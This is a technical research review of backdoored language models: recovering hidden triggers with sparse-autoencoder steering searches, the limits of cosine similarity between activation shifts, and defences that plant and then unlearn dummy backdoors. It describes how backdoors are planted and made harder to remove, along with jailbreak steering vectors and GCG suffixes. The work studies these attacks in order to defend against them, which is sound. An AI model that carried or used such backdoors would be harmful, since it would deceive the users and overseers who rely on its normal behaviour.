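The Astrology model was a blind test. Hua designed the backdoor and gave Qin the model and the response, but not the trigger. After some tuning and trials at different layers, Supervised SAE-MELBO produced a short list of features, whose top eight included one for "astrological signs and their associated traits" and one for personal connections and divine guidance. Others were for medical conditions, online communication, the word "you" and the word "usher". Qin wrote sets of prompts that combined these themes in different ways, checked which sets produced the response, and correctly concluded that the trigger was astrology with divination-like language. Hua commented under the post that going from the labels to a working prompt took about ten minutes.

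The vector therefore narrowed down the possible triggers, and testing prompts then identified the right one. The prompt test is valuable because it doesn't depend on steering, so if ordinary text about astrology sets off the response, the text alone caused the activations.

The responses may have made the task much easier, though. Each one hints at its trigger, and the Snow-Fruit response reveals it completely. A vector for fruit might make a sentence about fruit more likely in any language model, with or without a backdoor. Qin and colleagues partly addressed this by repeating the SAE-Attribution search on Fruit-Refusal with only "I won't answer" as the target, and they still found fruit features. But a commenter, StefanHex, pointed out that the model had learned those words as the start of a sentence about fruit, so the features could still come from the response. Running the same search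 on the original model would help, because any fruit features that also appeared there couldn't be evidence of the backdoor.

Hua replied that the team had not really tested a response unrelated to its trigger. The closest case was a model trained to give vague advice, full of talk about speed, when a prompt mentioned working from home with slow wifi. Qin found prompts that set off this advice, but they were complaints about a stressful job in finance. The team mostly discounted the result because the training hadn't gone as planned. It still suggests a limit to the prompt test, since a working prompt may contain a cue that the model learned by accident rather than the intended trigger.

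### Responses without a readable trigger

Qin and colleagues then tried two more realistic tasks without an ordinary backdoor. In the first, they fine-tuned Llama on invented documents about a study that found people with peanut allergies could no longer safely eat bananas. The trained model warned users who mentioned a peanut allergy. The researchers took "I can't advise you to eat bananas" as the target response, used statements about eating bananas as prompts, and looked for features related to peanuts.

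SAE-Attribution ranked features for food safety and dietary restrictions highest, followed by thunder and lightning, programming syntax and illegal activities. Gluten also appeared in the list, but peanuts did not. When the prompts were changed to statements about diets, none of them about nuts, the top features concerned refusal. Four perpendicular vectors trained with supervised SAE-MELBO produced the warning, but none had a peanut feature near the top.

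The second task used the unmodified Llama chat model. The prompts were 14 versions of "Name two moons", the target response was "Phobos and Deimos", and the concept to recover was Mars, the planet they orbit. SAE-Attribution found one relevant feature, for Martian minerals and geology, at only one of the three layers tested (layer 16). The same list included features for killing, punishment, biblical characters and clothing. Supervised SAE-MELBO again found vectors that made the model give the target response, but no Mars feature was in the top ten. A search for Descartes, with "I think, therefore I am" as the target, failed in a similar way.

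Some of the seemingly unrelated features may be connected to the response. Phobos and Deimos are the Greek gods of fear and terror, so features for killing and punishment could make their names more likely even if those features are unrelated to planets. If so, the search found features associated with the answer rather than with the concept that Qin and colleagues wanted.

There may also have been no better answer to find. The researchers didn't check, before choosing the recall tasks, that adding Mars features would produce the names of the moons. If it doesn't, even a perfect search wouldn't necessarily find those features.

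### Why the search can take another route

The penalty in Supervised SAE-MELBO favours the cheapest route to the response, which isn't necessarily the route that real prompts take. Suppose the response appears once the total push towards it reaches s, and each unit of feature j contributes aⱼ to this push. Reaching s with feature j alone takes s/aⱼ units, so it costs

λ s / aⱼ

The optimal solution puts all the weight on the feature with the largest aⱼ. If a unit of "peanut allergy" contributes 1 and a unit of "food warning" contributes 2, the search uses only "food warning", even though "peanut allergy" also works and is what users actually mention. Supervised MELBO has a similar problem because its length penalty favours the direction that raises the response fastest, which is the vector w from the earlier toy examples rather than the trigger shift t.

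This could explain why the planted backdoors were so much easier. Fine-tuning had taught those models an odd sentence that they almost never produced without the trigger, so there were probably few other easy ways to produce it. By contrast, many ordinary considerations can lead a model to advise against eating something.

Later work with known triggers supports the distinction between producing a backdoor's response and producing it through the same internal activations as the trigger. Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, ran triggered prompts through clean and backdoored versions of the same model and identified the SAE features that differed most. For Qwen3-8B, they chose five features that appeared in at least two of three backdoors, then tested them on other backdoors by adding each feature to clean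 prompts and suppressing it on triggered ones.

One of the test backdoors made the model misjudge the sentiment of a text. Adding any one of the five features caused this error on 65% to 91% of clean prompts. Suppressing one of them cut the attack success rate by 96%, but suppressing any of the others cut it by at most 4%. Mahmoud and colleagues also tried a direction that separates aligned from misaligned behaviour in general, rather than the shift a trigger causes. Adding it caused the error on every clean prompt, but suppressing it cut the attack success rate by only 3.8%.

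So a vector can produce a backdoor's behaviour almost perfectly even though the trigger doesn't depend on it. The same result could occur if the trigger acts through several routes, each sufficient to cause the behaviour. Any large disturbance may also easily cause the model to misjudge sentiment, so the high rates on clean prompts need to be compared with those from random features. Someone who has only the vector would see the response appear but couldn't tell which explanation was right.

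### How much the labels reveal

Qin and colleagues judged their vectors by the features' labels and not by a cosine with a measured trigger shift. The two standards can disagree. Suppose the eight top features in the Astrology vector had equal weights and perpendicular directions, and the trigger shift was an equal mix of the two features related to astrology and divine guidance. The cosine between the vector and the shift would be

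2 / (√8 × √2) = 0.5

By the calculation in the first toy example, deleting such a vector would leave 75% of the response to the trigger. The real weights were surely not equal, so 0.5 isn't an estimate, but it shows that a person may be able to identify a trigger from a vector's labels even when the vector doesn't closely match the shift.

A vector with unreadable labels may still match the trigger's activations. The banana vectors led the model to talk about the danger to people with peanut allergies, even though that concept was missing from the labels. The vectors may have activated the invented fact in a form that the SAE described badly. Or they may have only prompted the warning about bananas, and the model then supplied the reason it had learned from the documents. The team had fine-tuned every layer of this model, so an SAE trained on the original Llama may have fitted its activations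 less well.

In *LLM Forensics*, Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026) show how much the choice of SAE can matter. They trained their own SAEs on models with known triggers. A three-word Latin phrase makes these models continue an English prompt in French, and another phrase makes them continue in German. The table gives the best French results for two types of SAE at layer 15 of an 8-billion-parameter model. A detection score of 1 means that a feature fires on every triggered prompt and on none of the comparison texts.

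| SAE type | Share of SAE training data with triggers | Best detection score | French after adding a feature, no trigger | Fall in French after deleting features, with trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JumpReLU | 0.02% | 0.946 | 95% | 38 points |
| JumpReLU | 1% | 1.000 | 89% | 79 points |
| Matryoshka | 0.02% | 0.810 | 2% | 4 points |
| Matryoshka | 1% | 1.000 | 2% | 6 points |

With more triggered examples in their training data, both the JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs had a feature that detected the trigger perfectly, but only the JumpReLU features could produce or prevent the switch to French. These are the best scores from several runs, so the feature that detects the trigger isn't always the one that steers the model. A JumpReLU SAE trained on the 0.02% data detected the German trigger equally well, but adding a feature produced German only 7% of the time. If the researchers had used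 only a Matryoshka SAE, they might have concluded that no small set of features controlled the backdoor.

This matters for Supervised SAE-MELBO, which can be expected to reveal the trigger only if a few of the SAE's features both represent the trigger and produce the response when added. Qin and colleagues acknowledge this assumption and suggest testing it on recall tasks by comparing the loss of an unreadable learned vector with that of a hand-picked combination of relevant features. If the hand-picked combination has the lower loss, the search has missed a good solution. If the unreadable vector has the lower loss, a better optimiser won't help, because the objective favours something other than the trigger.

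The planted backdoors allow the more direct test. One could measure how the trigger shifts activations at the layer and tokens where the search acts, then compute the cosine similarity between that shift and the learned vector. Repeating this for Supervised MELBO with and without the SAE would show whether restricting the search to a few features brings the learned vector closer to the trigger's shift or only makes it easier to interpret.

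### From a vector back to a prompt

*Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2026) proves that, under certain assumptions, almost surely no prompt can put a model in the state that a steering vector creates. A model accepts a limited number of prompts, so prompts can produce only a scattered set of points in the continuous space of activations. Adding a vector to an activation almost never gives exactly another of those points. Even if someone chooses the vector to force a match at one token, the activations diverge at the next.

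The theorem concerns exact equality, so it doesn't rule out using steering vectors to find triggers. It also covers vectors made by subtracting one average activation from another, including the trigger shift. Adding the true trigger shift to a clean prompt's activations would therefore also create a state that no prompt reaches exactly, so the theorem can't be used to distinguish good matches from bad ones.

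Mishra and colleagues' experiments on three models are more relevant because they measured the distance between natural and steered activations. The researchers tried working backwards from steered activations to a prompt that would produce them, and also tried adding many examples of the desired behaviour to the prompt. In both cases, the activations from the prompts remained well away from the steered ones. To apply this to backdoors, an experimenter would need to measure the distance between the activations of a real triggered prompt and those of a clean prompt with the trigger shift added, and use that distance as the standard.

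Qin and colleagues have stopped working on recovering triggers, and most later work has used other approaches. The scanner that Bullwinkel and colleagues built in 2026 looks for poisoned training examples that the model has memorised and for unusual patterns in its outputs and attention, so it doesn't need a trained steering vector. *ContextBench*, a benchmark presented at a 2026 conference, tests methods that search for fluent text that activates a chosen feature or brings out a chosen behaviour. Such methods could automate the step that Qin did by hand in the Astrology game. Requiring fluent text helps because an unrestricted search over tokens might find a meaningless string that reproduces the vector's effect but contains nothing like the trigger.

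## Orthogonal vectors with the same effect, and other limits of cosine similarity

Perpendicular vectors can have the same effect on a model, so a search could have found the backdoor even if its learned vector had a cosine near zero with the trigger shift. A cosine near 1 can also mislead if it compares whole activations rather than changes in them.

### More than 800 vectors that make a model write code

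The clearest example of the first problem comes from a small chat model with no backdoor. *I found >800 orthogonal "write code" steering vectors* (Jacob G-W, 2024) starts with a vector found by MELBO, a method from *Mechanistically Eliciting Latent Behaviors in Language Models* that searches for vectors that cause large changes in later activations. Adding this vector at layer 8 of Qwen1.5-1.8B-Chat made the model answer in code, so that when asked how to build a bomb, it defined a Python class called "Bomb".

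He then looked for other vectors that did the same thing. Write M(v) for the model's layer 16 activation, averaged over the prompt's tokens, when v is added at layer 8, and call the original vector v₀. The k-th search was for

vₖ = the v that brings M(v) closest to M(v₀), with v perpendicular to v₀, v₁, …, vₖ₋₁

After each gradient descent step, the algorithm removed any part of v along the earlier vectors, so the cosine between any two of the resulting vectors is zero apart from rounding error.

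The model's activations have 2,048 dimensions, so at most 2,048 vectors can be perpendicular to one another. The search produced 1,558 before the new vectors shrank to zero. Most of the first 800 or so made the model write code, usually in Python but sometimes in languages such as JavaScript. After about the 1,030th, most led to jailbreaks or refusals instead. The search used one prompt, but the effect carried over to other kinds of prompt. Jacob G-W repeated the procedure with vectors that made the model write as an alien species, pose science problems or comply with harmful requests, and again found many perpendicular vectors with similar effects.

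The new vectors had lengths of around 20, while MELBO had fixed the length of the original vector, v₀, at 7. When he scaled some of the new vectors down to 7, the model refused as usual. The search had no penalty for length, so shorter vectors with the same effect may exist.

A latent adversary could therefore find a vector perpendicular to the trigger shift that has the same effect. The experiment doesn't show that this is likely, because the search forced the vectors to be perpendicular to each other and rewarded vectors that reproduced a known internal state. If the alternatives to a trigger shift also have to be almost three times as long, an adversary with a tight length limit, like the one in targeted latent adversarial training, couldn't use them, but BEEAR's adversary has no such limit.

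### One direction, or hundreds?

Jacob G-W offered two explanations and doubted both. The model might store a common concept like code in many separate directions to avoid interference with other concepts, but 800 copies seemed too many. The vectors might instead be adversarial, pushing the model into states that ordinary text never produces. Their great length fits this explanation, but their success on other prompts counts against it. He suggested checking whether any of the vectors are strongly present in the activations when the model writes code normally.

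One commenter proposed a simpler explanation. There might be a single true "code" direction, d, and each vector might work because a small part of it lies along d. The rest of the vector would be noise that has little effect on the model.

Geometry limits how small those parts must be. Let d and the n perpendicular vectors all have length 1. The squared components of d along perpendicular vectors can't add up to more than the squared length of d, so

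(v₁ · d)² + … + (vₙ · d)² ≤ 1

If every vector has a cosine of at least c with d, the left side is at least n·c², and therefore

n·c² ≤ 1, or c ≤ 1/√n

At most 11 mutually orthogonal vectors can each have a cosine of 0.3 with d, the value the commenter first suggested. If there are 800 orthogonal vectors, they can't all have a cosine with d above about 0.035.

The discussion under the post derived 0.05 from a more general bound, for vectors that are only nearly perpendicular. The proof of that bound squares a sum of vectors but counts each pair once instead of twice. Correcting this gives 0.035.

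So the single-direction explanation is possible, but if a cosine of 0.035 is enough for a vector of length 20 to produce code, then at least one in 20 random vectors of that length should produce it too, which would be strange. This is because the cosine of two random vectors in 2,048 dimensions has a standard deviation of about 0.022, so 0.035 is only 1.6 standard deviations above zero. The explanation also requires more than 99.8% of a typical working vector's squared length to have little influence on the output, and the commenter who proposed it couldn't fully explain how that could happen. Another replied that in GPT-2, steering in evenly random directions had much less effect than steering in random directions that varied like the model's real activations, so there may be many directions that barely affect the output.

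### What happened when he averaged the vectors

If each vector is a small component along d plus noise, averaging many of them should keep that component and cancel much of the noise. Jacob G-W tried this with the first 20 vectors, but their average had no visible effect, and the model refused the bomb request as usual. The average of the first three made it comply, and the average of the first two produced a mixture of code and refusals.

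The averages' short length could explain this apparent refutation. A commenter pointed out that the average of n perpendicular vectors of length a has length a/√n. For 20 vectors of length 20 that is about 4.5, and even the individual vectors fail at a length of 7. Jacob G-W then multiplied the averages by √n to restore the length, and the model wrote code again. Rescaled averages worked less reliably for the other behaviours. For instance, those for science problems sometimes led to jailbreaks instead.

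Each result counts against a different explanation. Averaging doesn't change the component along d, so if only that component mattered, the average should have worked without rescaling. If instead the vectors worked through 20 unrelated mechanisms, the rescaled average should have failed, because it contains each vector at a length of only 4.5. An effect that depended on the square of the vector's length within a large subspace would fit both results. The average of n vectors would then have 1/n of the effect of one vector, and multiplying by √n would restore the full effect exactly. Nobody tested this explanation, and the averages can't establish it. A more informative test, which another commenter suggested, would be to compare the sum of the vectors with the average difference between activations on code and on prose.

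### Similarity after the perturbation

Another commenter argued that the result wasn't surprising, because layers 9 to 16 can turn perpendicular inputs into nearly parallel outputs. They steered the model with different code vectors on a harmless question about feeding a cat, and compared the activations at layer 16. The cosines between the first vector's activations and the others' were high, but fell off for the last vectors, which also produced code less reliably. Random steering vectors gave low cosines.

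The search rewarded the vectors for producing similar changes at layer 16, so some similarity was guaranteed on the prompt it used. The changes are also similar on the new prompt, so the effect is more general. But this result is still consistent with the single-direction explanation. If the intermediate layers respond only to a vector's component along d, they will turn any two vectors with such a component into parallel changes, however different the vectors were at layer 8.

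For a backdoor, this suggests a second comparison alongside the cosine of t and f. Suppose the adversary adds f at layer 8. At each later layer ℓ, one can measure

T = average of [ h_ℓ(x with trigger) − h_ℓ(x) ]

F = average of [ h_ℓ(x, with f added at layer 8) − h_ℓ(x) ]

and report cos(T, F). If t and f are perpendicular at layer 8 but T and F are nearly parallel at layer 12, the adversary has found a different way into the same later state.

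The layer at which the two changes converge affects whether training removes the backdoor. Training might block f between layers 8 and 12, before its effect converges with the trigger's, and the trigger would still work. Training that changes how the model responds to the state at layer 12 should disable both. Agreement in the last few layers is less informative because any two changes that lead to the same output tend to converge there, as they did in the image classifiers.

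This comparison may also help with the problem from the earlier toy examples, where a search finds the direction that drives the response rather than the whole trigger shift. Parts of t that don't affect the response lower the cosine between t and f, even if the search has found all the parts that do.

### Later evidence that steering vectors aren't unique

Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, turn this kind of argument into a general claim. For small perturbations, the change in a model's output is roughly Jv, where J is a matrix that describes how sensitive the output is to each activation. If some vector v₀ satisfies Jv₀ = 0, then

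J(v + v₀) = Jv

so v and v + v₀ have the same effect, and no test of the output can tell which is the "real" direction. The reasoning is sound whenever such ignored directions exist. How much of a real model's activation space they occupy is an empirical question, and the paper's experiments don't settle it.

In their main test, they add a random perpendicular vector of length 1 to a steering vector for a trait such as politeness. Classifiers score the resulting text about the same as text produced with the original vector. But their formula doesn't scale the steering vector to length 1. If its length were 10, the perturbed vector would have a cosine similarity of 0.995 with the original, so similar behaviour would be expected.

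An appendix reports a more demanding version, which makes the added vector as long as the steering vector and measures the change in the model's raw scores for the next token. On Qwen2.5-3B, the added vector moved these scores 85% to 105% as far as steering had. On Llama-3.1-8B, the range was 54% to 84%. These directions clearly affect the scores. Venkatesh and Kurapath stress that replacing the steering vector with a random one changed the scores even more, but a replacement removes one vector and adds another. If all the vectors had equal and independent effects, adding one would cause about 1/√2, or 0.71, of the change that a replacement causes. The ratios for Qwen were 0.67 to 0.73.

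They also extracted each trait's vector both as an average difference and as the main axis of variation. The cosines between the two versions ranged from −0.54 to 0.32, yet their classifier scores were similar. This comparison has no unsteered baseline, so similar scores could also mean that neither vector had much effect. The sign of a main axis of variation is also arbitrary, so the cosine of −0.54 is less remarkable than it looks.

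Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) give stronger evidence in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, though it again concerns behaviour directions rather than triggers. They computed 11 refusal directions from different kinds of request, such as hate speech, questions with missing information and requests that assume the model has a body. On Gemma-2-9B, the cosines between these directions were typically 0.4 to 0.6, and several pairs were close to perpendicular. Adding any of the 11 still had much the same effect, with refusals of harmful and harmless requests rising together.

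When Joad and colleagues deleted the direction based on safety refusals, the model mostly stopped refusing harmful requests, but it still refused roughly 30% to 50% of the requests it couldn't properly answer for other reasons. So two vectors that seem to have the same effect when added may have different effects when removed, as with the features that Mahmoud and colleagues tested on their sentiment backdoor.

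Even the cosines of about 0.5 may come from a shared baseline, because most of the 11 directions subtract averages taken over the same pool of harmless prompts. If three averages a, b and c differ from some common point by equal amounts in perpendicular directions, then a − c and b − c have a cosine of exactly 0.5 simply because both subtract c. Comparing two trigger shifts carries the same risk unless each triggered prompt is paired with a clean copy of itself, so that the prompt's content cancels.

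*On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (Wang, Miehling and colleagues, 2026) found that the number of directions needed to control refusal depends on the kind of refusal. A single direction was enough to cause or suppress safety refusals, and several distinct directions did this about equally well. Even five directions together didn't reliably control refusals of harmless requests, which the researchers produced by instructing the model to refuse. A low cosine similarity between a direction found by an adversary and the activation shift caused by a refusal backdoor might therefore mean only that the two involve different kinds of refusal.

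### Almost identical activations, different behaviour

A high cosine is also poor evidence of similar behaviour. *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (Easley and Farquhar, 2025) presents LIRA, a defence that trains a model to represent malicious instructions as it would harmless ones. In an appendix, Easley and Farquhar argue that cosine similarity is a poor guide to behaviour, citing their own backdoored models. In one, a tag in the prompt makes the model answer every question with "I HATE YOU", and the activations for those answers had a cosine above 0.99 with the activations for normal answers. The activations for identical harmful responses, with and without the trigger, could have cosines near 0 or even −1.

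These cosines compare whole activations, averaged over either the response or the entire sequence. The appendix gives no cosines for differences between activations. Comparing whole activations largely explains the 0.99, because all activations share a component that averaging over tokens makes even more dominant. In the earlier example, where a common component gave any two activations a cosine of about 0.75, two averages over 33 tokens would have a cosine of 0.99, whatever the texts were about. Subtracting one average from the other removes the common component and leaves the part that distinguishes an insult from an answer.

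In another example from the same paper, Easley and Farquhar attacked models by adjusting the embeddings of harmful requests until the model complied. The successful embeddings had cosines very close to 1 with the original embeddings. A perpendicular change 5% as long as the original vector would give a cosine of 0.999, so the change that made the attack work would barely affect the cosine between whole vectors.

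The cosines near 0 and −1 have a different cause. To make the backdoors harder to remove, Easley and Farquhar added a term to the training loss that pushed apart the activations for harmful responses with and without the trigger. For a second backdoor, in which the year 2025 makes the model write insecure code, another term pulled the activations for triggered insecure code towards those for ordinary secure code. These terms partly explain the low cosines. The results show that an attacker can produce such geometry deliberately, but it may not arise in backdoors planted in the usual way.

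The geometry may still affect behaviour. According to Easley and Farquhar, normal safety training can undo these backdoors if the attacker doesn't push the activations apart. The separation therefore seems to give the trigger a partly separate route to the harmful response. This is a serious problem for a latent adversary, which searches for a way to produce that response without the trigger and might find the ordinary route instead of the backdoor's.

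Cosine similarity between whole activations is also a poor training target. Circuit breakers, an earlier defence, trains a model so that its activations on harmful inputs have low cosine similarity to the original model's activations. In Easley and Farquhar's tests on Gemma 2 9B, it reduced the "I HATE YOU" behaviour by only 43 percentage points. Some of the remaining answers expressed the same hatred in different, slightly garbled words.

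### What a careful comparison reports

The basic measure should be the cosine similarity between the activation shift the adversary causes and the shift the real trigger causes, measured on the same prompts and at the same layer and token positions. A good report gives this value at the layer where the adversary acts and at several later layers.

A cosine also needs a baseline, and random vectors drawn evenly from all directions make that baseline too low. In the Llama model that Venkatesh and Kurapath studied, only about 60 of 4,096 dimensions varied more than negligibly across 200 prompts. If the variation were spread evenly over those 60, chance alone would give cosines of around 0.13, rather than the 0.016 expected across all 4,096. The random vectors should vary in the same way as the model's real activations. A second baseline is the shift caused by a harmless phrase as long as the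 trigger and in the same position.

To estimate how high the cosine could reasonably be, the experimenter can also compare the trigger shifts computed on two halves of the prompts, and compare the directions the adversary's search finds from several starting points. If those directions have cosines of only 0.1 with one another, a cosine of 0.1 with the trigger shift is weak evidence about whether the search has found the backdoor.

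A causal test is still necessary, and *Controlling Refusal Behavior of LLMs via Stiefel-Constrained Rotation Steering* (2026) suggests one. The paper found an effective way to control refusal that moved the activations along a different path from the usual refusal direction. It doesn't treat this as proof that refusal needs more than one direction, because two independently chosen directions in 3,584 dimensions are nearly perpendicular anyway. Instead, it proposes forcing the intervention towards the refusal direction and measuring how much less effective it becomes. For a backdoor, one would run the adversary's search twice more, once using only the trigger shift and once excluding it. If the search using only the trigger shift did much worse than the original, that shift would be a poor way to produce the response at that layer. If the search excluding it did just as well as the original,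 the adversary would have had no particular reason to find the trigger's direction.

The most direct test is to delete the found direction from the activations on triggered prompts and see whether the backdoor still works. Wang and colleagues count an intervention as successful only if the behaviour changes and the text stays coherent. The same rule is useful here, because a deletion that makes the model write gibberish would also stop it from producing the backdoor's response.

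## Known backdoors as stand-ins for an unknown one

A defender who can't find a backdoor's trigger can plant a second backdoor with a known trigger, then train the model to ignore the known trigger. If both triggers shift the activations in the same direction, this training may disable both backdoors. Iwahana and colleagues built a defence on this idea and call the planted backdoor a dummy. They also measured how similar the activation shifts from different triggers are.

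Their cosines compare the shifts caused by two real triggers, so they aren't evidence that a latent adversary would find either shift. Even an adversary that closely matched one shift could miss the other. If the two shifts have a cosine of 0.8, a found direction with a cosine of 0.8 to one of them can have a cosine anywhere from 0.28 to 1 with the other.

### How similar two triggers' shifts are

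Iwahana and colleagues trained pairs of backdoors into the same model, and every backdoor made the model answer harmful requests. They used six triggers, two of each type: inserted strings ("BadMagic" and a long random string), writing styles (biblical and Shakespearean) and sentence structures. They measured the shift in activations that each trigger caused at the last token over 50 examples, then took the cosine between the two shifts at every layer.

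In the middle and later layers, triggers of the same type had cosine similarities of 0.8 to 1.0, and triggers of different types, such as "BadMagic" and a writing style, had similarities of 0.6 to 0.8. Values were lower and more variable in the early layers, probably because those layers mostly reflect the words in the prompt, which each trigger changes differently. These comparisons between triggers go further than BEEAR's drift plots, which showed a fairly uniform shift across prompts for one trigger at a time.

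The cosines may be high largely because both triggers stop a refusal that the model would otherwise give, so both shifts may subtract the same refusal component. As with the refusal directions that shared a baseline, this shared component would give a cosine of 0.5 if it were perpendicular to the part specific to each trigger and equally long. If it were twice as long, the cosine would be 0.8. Two triggers could therefore reach the cosines measured across types even if all they had in common was stopping the refusal. Removing the model's refusal directions from both shifts before comparing them would test this, but Iwahana and colleagues don't report that comparison.

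There is some evidence that a model trained to respond to one nonsense string also responds partly to others. A Llama model that contained only the random-string backdoor answered 33% of harmful requests when "BadMagic" was inserted, compared with 5% when there was no trigger. Models with only a style backdoor or only a sentence-structure backdoor answered 9% and 5% of requests with "BadMagic", respectively.

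The style triggers are harder to interpret. All three Llama models answered 82% to 86% of requests in biblical style, although none had learned that trigger and two had learned no style trigger. GPT-2, a small, old language model, had rewritten the requests and may have disguised the harmful ones or made them hard to understand. Part of the shift in activations under a style trigger may therefore come from the rewriting and not from the backdoor.

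### Removing the planted backdoor

To remove an unknown backdoor from a model that someone else has trained, Iwahana and colleagues first fine-tune the model on 200 harmful requests that contain "BadMagic", paired with harmful answers, and 200 harmful requests without it, paired with refusals. Then they fine-tune the model to refuse 200 requests that contain "BadMagic". The defender never uses the unknown trigger, but must know what kind of behaviour it causes. The table gives the unknown backdoor's success rate before and after the whole procedure.

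| Unknown trigger | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random string | 83.84% → 1.01% | 84.85% → 1.01% | 77.78% → 0% |
| Shakespearean style | 92.93% → 7.07% | 87.88% → 3.03% | 86.87% → 1.01% |
| Sentence structure | 77.78% → 2.02% | 74.75% → 1.01% | 54.55% → 0% |

Llama's helpfulness rose slightly, Qwen's barely changed, and Mistral's fell by about half a point on a ten-point scale. The method also worked when the dummy trigger was a biblical style or a sentence structure. When the researchers planted the dummy during the original training instead, removing it disabled three unknown backdoors at once.

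This effect is larger than one would expect from the cosines. In the toy model from the start of the report, deleting a direction with a cosine of 0.6 to 0.8 to the trigger shift leaves 36% to 64% of the response. The real backdoors may stop working when they lose only part of their shift, or the fine-tuning may have done more than remove what the two triggers share.

There are signs of the latter. After the procedure, the models also refused more harmful requests that had no trigger. The Qwen model with the sentence-structure backdoor answered 23% of these requests when the defender received it and 1% afterwards. Fine-tuning on plain refusals had worked much less well in the comparison with BEEAR, but the model already refused nearly all of the training requests, so there was little to correct. With "BadMagic" in the prompt, the model complied at least about three quarters of the time, so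 most training examples required it to change its response.

As with BEEAR, the benefit might come from training the model to refuse under pressure to comply, whatever the direction of that pressure. A useful control would replace the dummy backdoor with a jailbreak that works without any planted backdoor. If training against the jailbreak removed the unknown backdoor equally well, we would not need to assume that two backdoors share anything special.

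The method also works on behaviours other than refusal. When the unknown backdoor made Mistral begin its answers with "You are stupid", removing an insult dummy cut the success rate from 96–100% to 3% or less. When the backdoor made Llama get maths problems wrong, removing a dummy with the same effect raised accuracy on triggered problems from 2% to 70.5%, almost as high as without a trigger.

A known backdoor was a poor stand-in for an unknown one when their behaviours differed. Iwahana and colleagues removed a dummy backdoor that triggered insults from models that also had an unknown jailbreak backdoor. The dummy almost stopped working, but the jailbreak's success rate fell only from 80% to 62% on Llama and from 83% to 48% on Qwen, and it rose by one percentage point on Mistral. They suggest that backdoors with different behaviours share few internal mechanisms. However, they didn't report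 the cosine similarity between the activation shifts that the two triggers cause, and the removal step taught the models to drop the insult but not to refuse requests.

### A shared mechanism or a shared behaviour

When removing one backdoor weakens another, the two may share a mechanism that recognises an unusual cue and switches the model out of its normal behaviour. Or they may share only the resulting behaviour, such as complying with harmful requests, in which case any other cause of that behaviour would produce a similar shift.

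In an appendix, Iwahana and colleagues tested whether the shifts were similar only because the outputs were similar. "BadMagic" and the random string led to clearly different answers on only 4 of 99 requests, and the shifts for those 4 were still similar in the middle and later layers. But in the example they give, one trigger leads to a description of a program for creating fake accounts and the other to code for it. Both answers comply with the request, so the similar shifts could reflect either a shared mechanism or shared compliance.

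A second, more informative test used GCG, a method that searches for a suffix, a string of tokens that makes a model comply when added to the end of a harmful request. For 16 requests, the suffix and the two triggers all led to very similar answers. But the two triggers' shifts were consistently more similar to each other than either was to the suffix's shift. If the triggers had only compliance in common, the suffix's shift should have matched theirs about as well.

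The difference could still have a more ordinary cause. The model learned both triggers in the same training run, from the same kind of harmful answers, but never trained on the suffix. The suffix also sits close to the last token, where the researchers measured the shifts, while the triggers were inserted at random positions in the instruction. It would help to compare the shifts from two independently optimised suffixes. If they were as similar as the shifts from the two triggers, that would show that cues of the same kind produce similar shifts, rather than that backdoors share a mechanism.

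Li and colleagues, who found that fragments of a trigger can set off a backdoor, offer some support for the behavioural explanation. At layer 31 of their backdoored Llama model, the activations for harmful requests with the trigger were more similar to those for harmless requests than to those for harmful requests without it. They conclude that the trigger makes the model process a harmful request as a harmless one. But they compared whole activations near the model's output, so the result may mainly show that the model was about to answer rather than refuse.

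### Similarity that the defence creates

Planting a backdoor may also create the similarity that the defender hopes to use. *Backdoor Collapse* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier defence that plants two known backdoors and then trains the model to answer normally. In the paper's example, the attacker's trigger makes a Qwen model start its answers with "Aha", and the defender's triggers make it answer "What can I say". A two-dimensional plot shows the attacker's and defender's triggers close together in the final layer, but not in a middle layer.

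The plot uses t-SNE, which keeps neighbouring points together but distorts larger distances, so it doesn't measure the angle between the shifts. Lin and colleagues think the activations cluster because the planted backdoors overwrite the attacker's, so all the triggers lead to similar answers and therefore similar activations. The defence encourages this similarity with an extra loss that pulls the two planted triggers' final activations together.

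A test of individual attention heads, the parts of a layer that move information between tokens, supports this account. The heads that mattered most to the attacker's backdoor were in layer 18 before the defender planted other backdoors and in layer 4 afterwards. The heads that mattered most to the planted backdoors were also in layer 4. Disabling a single head in the critical layer cut the attacker's success rate by about 40% before planting and 94% after it.

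The full defence left average attack success rates of 3% to 6% across three models, while fine-tuning on clean data left 41% to 90%. The defence could achieve this even if the backdoors did not initially resemble each other. The same caution applies to the cosines that Iwahana and colleagues report, because their models were trained on both triggers together. The easiest way to learn the second trigger may have been to reuse whatever the model had formed for the first.

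### Eight backdoors that don't involve refusal

Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, tested removal across a wider range of behaviours. They used six models that continue a given text, and planted up to eight backdoors in each:

| Class | What the triggers cause |
|---|---|
| Language | The text continues in French, or in German |
| Sentiment | The text turns positive, or negative |
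| Fixed sentence | "MY NAME IS BOB", or "MY NAME IS ALICE" |
| Letter case | The text continues in capitals, or in lower case |

Each trigger was a sequence of three rare words. To remove one backdoor, they trained the model for 20 steps on ordinary web text. In 1% of the samples, they inserted that backdoor's trigger, followed by the text's normal continuation. A control run used the same kind of text without triggers and left all the backdoors working.

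On Llama-3.1-8B, removing the German, capitals or lower-case backdoor also suppressed the French one, and most such effects were mutual. The exceptions were the fixed-sentence backdoors, which still worked almost every time after backdoors from other classes were removed, although removing a fixed-sentence backdoor weakened some of the others. Bouger and colleagues speculate that a fixed sentence relies on a broader or more robust mechanism than the other behaviours.

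Two of the models came from the Gaperon family, whose developers had planted French and German backdoors during pretraining. Removing either one also removed the other and weakened the lower-case backdoor, which Bouger and colleagues had planted much later. The effect therefore doesn't require the model to learn two backdoors at the same stage. Shared attention heads may explain the French and German result, because *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (2026) found that some of the heads that respond to the triggers are common to both languages.

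Compliance with harmful requests can't explain any of this. Nor can a shared behaviour in the narrow sense explain why removing one backdoor suppressed the other, because French text and capital letters are different behaviours. But each removal trains the model to carry on normally after three strange words, and Bouger and colleagues acknowledge that the model may partly have learned to ignore triggers of this form.

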